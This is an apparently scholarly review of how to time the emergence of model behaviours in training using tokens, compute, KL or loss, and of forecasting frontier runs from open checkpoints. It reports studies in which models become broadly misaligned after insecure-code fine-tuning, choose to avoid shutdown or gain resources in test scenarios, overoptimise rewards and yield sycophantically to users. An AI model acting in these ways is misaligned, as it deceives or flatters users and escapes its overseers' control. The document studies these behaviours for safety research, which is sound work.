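The researchers compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model gave better answers from the start and gained less from training. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL in both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This is encouraging but limited evidence for using KL as a common clock, because the study compared only two sizes, just five times apart, and used an artificial stand-in for human judgment.

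The two models may also have peaked at the same d after different numbers of updates. In these experiments, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. The two models took the same number of updates to reach that d only if d grew at the same rate in both.

Another of the experiments supports KL as a clock for runs that use the same method. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. Adding this penalty changed how quickly a run's KL increased, but not its gold reward at each KL. With proxy reward as the clock, the runs' gold rewards would not have matched, because the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward at the same KL.

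The result was the opposite across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a given improvement, and the two methods looked more alike at equal proxy reward. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare amounts of optimisation between methods. A model's style can change greatly without affecting either reward, and a small, targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour.

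Later work has extended the law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of preference data. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, performance scaled roughly as

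√min(ln M, KL),

where M is the number of labelled comparisons. Once KL outgrows the logarithm of M, moving further from the starting model no longer helps. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles that logarithm. A KL reading at which one developer's model stops improving may therefore be well within the useful range for a developer with more data.

### Curves in reinforcement-learning compute

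For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, researchers usually plot success against the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to find a curve that predicts the later part of a run from the earlier part. They fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling R approaches with unlimited compute. C is the compute spent so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to what the researchers found for their own recipe, a model has made 20% of its gain at half of C_mid and 80% at twice C_mid.

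A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's run closely predicted the next 50,000. The method also worked for a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, with 17 billion active parameters. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute.

The size of that lead depends on the clock. The 8-billion-parameter model made 7,400 updates in 100,000 GPU-hours, and Scout made 7,100 in 50,000. If each of Scout's updates took about the same time, it passed the smaller model after roughly 2,400 updates. In that case, its lead was sixfold in GPU-hours but only about threefold in updates. Neither figure includes pretraining compute.

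GPU-hours also depend on engineering. When the researchers let the chips that write answers keep working while others updated the weights, the chips spent less time idle and the model approached nearly the same ceiling in fewer GPU-hours. A behaviour could therefore appear after fewer GPU-hours in one run than in another because that run's developer had scheduled the chips better. Measuring training in money has a similar problem. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) plots the coding scores of two models against the cumulative cost of reinforcement learning, which came to $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller. The plot is useful for budgeting, but it would change with the price of chips.

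Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, counted arithmetic operations instead. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At equal amounts of training data, larger models always failed less often. At equal compute, this was mostly true too, but the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first because each of its updates took less compute, so it could make more of them. Which of those two models is ahead therefore depends on the clock, as it did for OPT in pretraining.

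They also found that the number of distinct problems mattered less than the total number of training examples. With that total fixed, reusing each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but reusing it 100 times led to overfitting. This supports counting every attempt, including repeats, when episodes are the clock.

Even with compute matched, the models may have started from very different places. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested how much this matters. They pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then gave a selection of checkpoints reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most runs stopped long before any ceiling, so the researchers fitted a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

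R = R_ref + b(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

R_ref is the success rate at a chosen reference compute C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. R_ref was higher when pretraining loss was lower, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the reference. b rose with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. The same pattern held when a 1-billion-parameter language model was trained on mathematics starting from 14 different pretraining checkpoints.

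Rearranging the line gives the compute at which a model passes a threshold θ:

log₁₀ C = log₁₀ C_ref + (θ − R_ref)/b.

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points, a model that starts 5 points behind needs about three times as much compute to pass the threshold. Researchers who compare two sizes by reinforcement-learning compute should therefore report the models' pretraining losses, and ideally match them. Shen and colleagues measured compute in arithmetic operations rather than hours because the time an operation takes can differ greatly between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

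Extrapolating either curve beyond the data is risky. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits both to the first 200 updates of two runs, then extends the runs to 350 updates, nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 updates, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicts. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. If a threshold lies beyond the data, the straight line will always predict a point at which the model reaches it, while the S-shaped curve may predict that the model never does.

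### When expressed values shift

The compute curves measure success at the task being trained. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead tracked the opinions that models express. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. At each checkpoint, they asked the model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and the death penalty, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

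Their clock is the share of a training stage completed. They define drift time as the share of the stage's updates a model needs to bring the probability of a stance close to its highest or lowest value in that stage. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values, usually very early in the stage.

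The shift does seem to come early, but the figure of 0.09 looks unreliable. The researchers trained for about 6,000 updates (three passes through 256,000 conversations in batches of 128) and saved a checkpoint every 500. A drift time of 0.09 is roughly the first saved checkpoint, so the shift could have come at any point before it. They also trained on Alpaca, a smaller set of artificial examples, for about 1,100 updates with a checkpoint every 100, so the first checkpoint again falls at 9%. Models could therefore appear to shift at the same time on both datasets even if one had made five times as many updates as the other.

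The learning-rate schedule also affects how early the shift appears. The rate rose over the first 3% of the stage and then fell along a cosine curve. If it fell to zero, the first 9% of updates account for about 15% of the summed learning rates, so the shift is still early on a clock that uses this sum, but less strikingly so.

Preference optimisation changed the models' stances much less. On three topics the changes were mostly below 0.2, and the largest was 0.27. The researchers attribute this to the standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar positions. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite positions on each topic, the effect depended on the algorithm. With supporting answers marked as preferred, DPO, which learns directly from the pairs, raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53, while PPO, a reinforcement-learning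 method, left it unchanged.

This comparison matches PPO and DPO by the share of the training stage completed, but they had probably not moved equally far from the starting model. PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, and weakening that penalty led to larger shifts. DPO's learning rate was also twenty times as high as PPO's. PPO may have preserved the model's values largely because it kept the whole model near its starting point. Plotting the model's stances against KL would show whether the two algorithms also differ at equal distance.

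A coarser clock is the training stage, which researchers can use with a frontier model if they can train its pretrained version. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released models, which had been through every stage. The fine-tuned models scored much like the released ones on tests of unsafe answers, excessive refusals, cheating on a programming task and other behaviours. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues about which stage matters most, though the team warns that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The comparison doesn't show when during fine-tuning the behaviours arose.

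### When narrow training spreads

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the point in fine-tuning when this happens in 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters.

The researchers trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code for about 40 updates, and a second copy on secure code for comparison. They saved about eight checkpoints per run and had each checkpoint complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model graded the completions. They did this with two random seeds. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly worse than their secure-code copies with both seeds. Three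 others did with one seed.

The table shows the last checkpoint before the difference became significant, measured on two clocks. Task progress is the share of the insecure-coding skill that the model had learned by that checkpoint.

| Model | Parameters | Last safe update | Task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 671 billion | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 671 billion | 8 | 100% |
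| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 235 billion | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 235 billion | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 32 | 100% |

The number of updates before a model becomes misaligned varies more than fourfold across the seven runs, and the largest chat model becomes misaligned first. When the clock is task progress instead, all seven runs become misaligned late. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task.

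The update counts don't support the claim that larger models turn earlier. The researchers set the learning rate separately for each model, so eight updates may change one model as much as thirty change another. The 671-billion-parameter base model turned last, and one Qwen3-235B run took twice as many updates to turn as the other, although only the seed differed. Measuring in compute would change the comparison again, because an update takes more compute in some models than in others.

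Task progress lines the runs up better, partly because it stops at 100%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned the whole task by update 8 in one run, so this clock can't distinguish any of the later checkpoints. It also barely distinguishes some runs that behave quite differently. In an experiment with GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76% of the misalignment but kept 98% of task performance.

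The training data can change when misalignment appears on either clock. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after only 39% of the progress. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found in artificial data that misalignment also spread more widely from tasks the model had already learned well. The models that stayed aligned for 40 updates count only as models that had not become misaligned by then. In *BLOCK-EM*, a method that largely prevented misalignment during one epoch failed when training continued for several more.

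Loss on the fine-tuning examples is a more sensitive clock than task progress because it can keep falling after the model has effectively mastered the task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) plots alignment scores against this loss, mostly for 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. In most cases misalignment grew steadily as the loss fell, though in some the loss levelled off early.

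They then trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some in which the rate repeatedly rose and fell. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower loss was clearly better aligned, and found no meaningful difference once they had tested enough answers. For this model and dataset, fine-tuning loss therefore put the runs on a common clock, which a count of updates would not have done. Because the experiment used a single model, it can't show whether a model ten times larger would become misaligned at the same loss. Repeating Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison of model sizes while recording both fine-tuning loss and KL at every checkpoint would test that directly.

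## Forecasting a frontier run from small open runs

Frontier runs have no public checkpoints, so any claim about when a behaviour arises in them is a forecast from smaller runs. That forecast can be wrong even if all the smaller runs agree. Two invented behaviours illustrate this. Behaviour X arises when a model's loss falls to 2.3, whatever its size, and behaviour Y arises when a model has seen 20 billion tokens, whatever its loss.

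The loss law gives the token count for X. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refits the law to data from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments and gets E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658, the constants that earlier sections used in rounded form. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the extra loss from having few parameters is

482.01 / (7 × 10^9)^0.3478 = 0.1815.

That leaves 2.3 − 1.8172 − 0.1815 = 0.3013 for the shortage of text, so X arises after

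D = (2,085.43 / 0.3013)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 31.5 billion tokens.

The same calculation for four sizes gives:

| Parameters | Tokens at X | Tokens at Y | Which comes first | Compute at X | Compute at Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 344 billion | 20 billion | Y | 2.1 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| 7 billion | 31.5 billion | 20 billion | Y | 1.3 × 10^21 | 8.4 × 10^20 |
| 70 billion | 14.4 billion | 20 billion | X | 6.0 × 10^21 | 8.4 × 10^21 |
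| 400 billion | 11.3 billion | 20 billion | X | 2.7 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^22 |

Larger models reach X after fewer tokens but mostly after more compute. The exception is the 1-billion-parameter model, which needs more compute than the 7-billion one because a loss of 2.3 is close to the lowest it can reach. On the loss clock, X stays at 2.3 by definition, while Y moves from 2.53 in the smallest model to 2.22 in the largest.

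The order reverses at about 19.5 billion parameters. Someone who studied only smaller models would always see Y arise before X and might reasonably conclude that the order is stable. The largest model in Liu and colleagues' comparison of emergence orders has 13 billion parameters. At that size, X would arise at 23 billion tokens, just after Y, so checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart might not show which came first.

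X appears 324 billion tokens after Y in the 1-billion-parameter model, but only 11.5 billion tokens after Y in the 7-billion-parameter model. When the gap between two behaviours shrinks like this as models grow, the behaviours may be following different clocks. If so, their order in small models is a poor guide to their order in a large one.

A shrinking gap doesn't always end in a reversal. Even an infinitely large model would need 8.7 billion tokens to reach the loss of 2.3 at which X arises. If Y arose at 5 billion tokens, the gap would shrink from 339 billion tokens in the smallest model to 6 billion in the largest, but it would never close. Two small models also don't show where a reversal will happen. Extrapolating the ratio of X's token count to Y's from 1 and 7 billion parameters, as a straight line on logarithmic axes, puts the crossing at about 10 billion parameters, half the true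 figure.

The result depends little on the choice of fit for the law. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, X arises at 203 billion tokens in the smallest model, much earlier than in the table, but the other three token counts change by 2% or less. With these constants, the order reverses at 20.4 billion parameters.

### How frontier runs differ from open ones

The example assumes the four runs differ only in size. Real frontier runs also differ from small open ones in how long they train, how they batch text, what text they use late in training, and how much their developers disclose.

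Most developers now train well past the compute-optimal point, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to use. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, the compute-optimal model of 2022, and 554 for Qwen2.5-32B. For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio depends on whether one counts all parameters or only the active ones. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 tokens per parameter, or 484 per active parameter. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two more recent mixture-of-experts models. Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 21 per parameter, and Flash has 284 billion and trained on 32 trillion, about 113 per parameter.

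Small open models are often trained even further past that point than large ones. The 0.9B K2-Horizon model, for example, was trained on 5,600 tokens per parameter. But more text can't lower a small model's loss below its floor. A run that trains a 400-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens is roughly the size and length of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run. How much of such a run could a smaller model match on the loss clock with unlimited text?

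| Smaller model | The large model passes its floor after | Share of the large run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 28 billion tokens | 0.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 270 billion tokens | 1.7% |
| 32 billion parameters | 2.3 trillion tokens | 15% |

These figures come from extrapolating the law far beyond the runs used to fit it, and better training text would change them. Still, a 1-billion-parameter model probably matches only the very beginning of a frontier run on the loss clock. A behaviour that arises later in the large run may never arise in the small one.

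Batches are larger too, and they change during the run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grew to 94.4 million tokens, 45 times Pythia's. At that size, 33 trillion tokens take about 350,000 updates, and the smaller early batches add some more. So this run was 110 times as long as a Pythia run in tokens but only about two and a half times as long in updates. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) surveys recent open models and finds that most of them change batch size partway, usually in stages that the developers chose by rule of thumb.

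Applying the induction-head law to such a run requires the batch size at the time of the event, but *DeepSeek-V4* describes the smaller model's starting batch only as "small". Using the final batch size of 75.5 million tokens to predict an event in the first few billion tokens could give a badly wrong answer.

Developers also change the data mixture late in pretraining, often in a stage called mid-training, which adds higher-quality text, long documents or examples of instructions and answers. A behaviour that depends on this data will appear when the developer adds the data, whatever the model's size.

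Finally, outsiders may know only a rough compute total. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If all of that went to pretraining, the model could have had 2.8 trillion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, or had 0.8 trillion active parameters and trained on 100 trillion tokens. An event at 500 billion tokens would come 1.7% of the way through the first run and 0.5% of the way through the second.

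### An experiment on when the text arrives

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it plays the part of one. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and stories. The AI systems misbehave in one model's synthetic documents, while in the other's they consider misbehaving and choose not to.

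The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action would help an AI system to, say, avoid being shut down or gain resources. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for 2,671 of the scenarios and none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training:

| Text about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
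|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect, including on scenarios they didn't cover, but the documents about misaligned AI had a small effect that didn't extend to scenarios they didn't cover.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AI was worse than the ordinary-text model before post-training but better afterwards. Post-training can therefore reverse a ranking of pretrained models before release.

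To find out when such text has the most effect, Tice and colleagues added the documents at different points:

- throughout pretraining and mid-training, about 5.5 billion tokens in all;
- only in mid-training, the last 9% of the run, about 500 million tokens;
- only in a further billion tokens after mid-training, half of them synthetic.

Before post-training, text added later in training changed the models' choices most. After post-training, the model trained on text about aligned AI throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. The model trained on such text only at the very end chose it 15.2% of the time, with less than a tenth as much of that text.

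This suggests that counting only the relevant text would not fix the token clock. The model that saw the documents throughout training had seen eleven times as much relevant text as the one that saw them at the end, yet before post-training its behaviour had changed less. A usable clock for this behaviour would have to account for how recently the model saw the text as well as how much it saw.

The experiment has one model size and one run per condition, so it gives no direct evidence on how the effect changes with scale. Each run used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule, or roughly 1/22,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of such text would be enough in a larger model. The experiment also tested only choices between two written options.

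It is also unclear how long such effects last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. But the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. This may be because their documents came to only about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of the smallest amount that Tice and colleagues used.

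### Sycophancy in open models

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users, now has better checkpoint evidence than any other alignment-relevant behaviour. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured it at 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 open models.

Their test starts with a short account of something a person did. The researchers write the model's first verdict for it, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The score is how much more often the model abandons the first verdict after the opinion than after the neutral remark.

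In three models of roughly similar size, sycophancy arrived at three different stages:

- K2-Horizon 3.7B showed it at its first public checkpoint, with no sustained trend over the 53 checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training.
- OLMo 3 7B went from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 updates of mid-training, when text containing instructions entered the mixture.
- Apertus 8B stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 in supervised fine-tuning.

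The date for K2-Horizon is only an upper limit, since the behaviour could have arisen any time before that checkpoint. Even so, tokens can't be the common clock. Apertus had seen more than twice as much text by the end of pretraining as OLMo 3 saw in its whole run, yet it yielded less. Huang and Cai attribute the differences to data and recipe, but they can't isolate a cause because the models also differ in size and training length. Apertus makes a simple explanation harder still, because its pretraining text included instructions too.

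Later training raised or lowered the average amount of yielding, typically by about 0.11. Post-training had a much larger effect on which questions a model yields on. The checkpoint from just after Tülu 3 70B's own preference training was right 90% of the time in predicting the fifth of questions on which the final model yields most, while a different assistant built from the same pretrained model was right only about half the time. Since even a model with the same size and pretraining predicts these questions poorly, a small model from another developer is unlikely to show which questions a frontier model yields on most.

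Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion about timing from three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three tests of sycophancy. In all nine combinations, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

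But scores on the three tests change differently during training. Supervised fine-tuning made all three models more likely to echo a user's opinions and less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions then rose from 82% to 94% in the final reinforcement-learning stage. The claim that sycophancy arises in fine-tuning is therefore true of only some kinds of sycophancy.

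Internal signs of a behaviour can appear long before the behaviour itself. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines directions in a model's internal activity that make its answers more evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous when strengthened. It reports that such directions form within 0.22% of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining and 1.4% of Apertus 8B's. The second figure is Apertus's first available checkpoint, so the difference is not evidence that Apertus was slower. The direction for evil was about as strong as it would get by 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

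Some harmful behaviours appear only late in post-training. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no measured difference in harmful exploits at the start of reinforcement learning but differed substantially by the end. A small run that stops early can miss such behaviours, including the late misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein found after training on insecure code.

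### Snapshots from frontier runs

Little comparable evidence is public for frontier models, although their developers do test them during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several snapshots, with and without safety training, to track changes in capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. Another Anthropic card, released by April 2026, has a short section on monitoring behaviour during training. The commentary *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its summary for Opus 4.8, calls a trend across training its "most concerning".

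Such reports can show that a behaviour changed during training. To compare the change with an open run, an outsider would also need the snapshot's token count, compute or loss, which a label such as "helpful-only" doesn't provide.

A developer who tests snapshots may also act on the results. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the forum writer nostalgebraist criticises the Claude 4 system card on these grounds, and argues that Anthropic uses the tests to guide training until the model passes most of them, so passing is weak evidence of safety. Acting on the results also makes it harder to tell when in training a behaviour emerged. If a developer sees sycophancy rising and changes the data, the later trajectory reflects that correction as well as the model's own development.

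### How often small runs predict large ones

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly enough to extrapolate as loss fell. On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much or showed no trend.

As with matched loss, the choice of validation text could reverse a comparison. On a test of questions about a passage, measuring loss on program code instead of web pages changed which of two training collections seemed better. Two research groups with different experimental set-ups had ten tasks in common, and three of these showed clearly different trends between the groups. One of the three, a test of yes-or-no questions, looked flat in one group's results only because that group's models covered a narrow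 range of loss.

Gadre and colleagues' own result is more encouraging. They predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, using experiments with a twentieth of the compute. But they averaged over 17 tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model had beaten chance by 10 points. They also say that individual tasks are harder to predict. Krajewski and colleagues, who defend direct forecasts of accuracy, likewise left out results less than 5 points above chance when fitting their law.

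These exclusions make sense for forecasting how well a model will do something it can already partly do. But they also remove the case that matters most here, behaviours that small models don't yet show. Lourie and colleagues studied scores rather than emergence times, so the 39% doesn't estimate how often emergence times transfer. The figure does mean that researchers have to demonstrate predictability for each behaviour before relying on it.

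Poor tuning can make the small runs misleading. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters using many different training settings. They couldn't fit a scaling law for loss with 4 or 16 settings per size, but with 256 they got an accurate one. Good settings were also rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 8% of the settings they tried came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. A family such as Pythia offers one recipe per size. If the recipe suits the larger models better, the small ones will reach events late, and size will seem to matter more than it does.

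The mix of runs also matters, because runs with a fixed number of tokens per parameter can't separate the effect of model size from that of token count. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the loss law to two sets of runs, one with a fixed ratio and one without. On Wikipedia text, the fitted constant A was 4.26 million with the fixed ratio and 239 without it.

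### A procedure for reporting a forecast

The following procedure makes a forecast fail in public if it is going to fail:

1. Write down the behaviours, tests and thresholds before looking at any trajectory.
2. Date each behaviour in several small runs, with more than one seed per size and varied numbers of tokens per parameter where possible.
3. Set aside the largest open run that has enough checkpoints.
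4. Predict each behaviour's date in that run under at least two clocks, such as tokens and loss.
5. Compare the predictions with the actual dates, allowing for checkpoint spacing and differences between seeds.
6. State the result as a claim about order, a claim about timing, or neither.

The invented behaviours show why the third step is essential. Suppose a researcher has dated X and Y in the 7-billion-parameter model and holds out one with 32 billion parameters:

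| Forecast from the smaller model | X in the larger model | Y in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 31.5 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| Equal compute | 6.9 billion tokens | 4.4 billion tokens |
| Equal loss | 17.2 billion tokens | 11.9 billion tokens |
| Actual date | 17.2 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |

The forecast wrongly places Y before X under all three clocks. Changing the clock preserves the order, so repeating the forecast under more clocks would never reveal the error. Comparing the forecast with the held-out run reveals it, and also shows that loss predicts X and tokens predict Y.

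The researcher could then report a timing result for each behaviour on its own clock and withdraw the claim about order. To convert the result for X into a token count for a frontier run, they would still need that run's loss curve.

Among real models, the 7B and 32B K2-Horizon models suit this test well, with the 32B model held out as the one to forecast. Their checkpoints are widely spaced, so they suit it only for behaviours that arise late enough in training to be tracked across several checkpoints. A second model family would be needed to separate the effect of tokens from that of updates.

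For a claim about order, the behaviours should appear in the same order in every run, including the held-out one, and the gaps between them should not shrink as models grow. For a claim about timing, one clock should predict the held-out date to within the expected error. If two clocks both do this but give different dates for the frontier run, the forecast should be the whole range between those dates.

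A method that passes the test must still extrapolate far beyond the open runs, because the largest known run used more than a hundred times as much compute as the 32B K2-Horizon model. Gadre and colleagues predicted loss across a 300-fold difference in compute, but average task error across only a 20-fold one. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on a programming test from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the training recipe at every size. Someone forecasting another company's model has to extrapolate across a similar range of compute and also account for a different recipe.

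The wording of the final claim should reflect all this. Here is an overclaimed sentence based on the OLMo 3 result:

"Sycophancy emerges in mid-training, so developers of frontier models need to test for it only from then on."

A corrected version would be:

The tendency to yield to a user's stated opinion rose sharply early in mid-training in OLMo 3 7B and rose during fine-tuning in Apertus 8B. In K2-Horizon 3.7B, it was already present at the first public checkpoint. These runs don't support a prediction of when the tendency will appear in a frontier run, or what it will come before or after.
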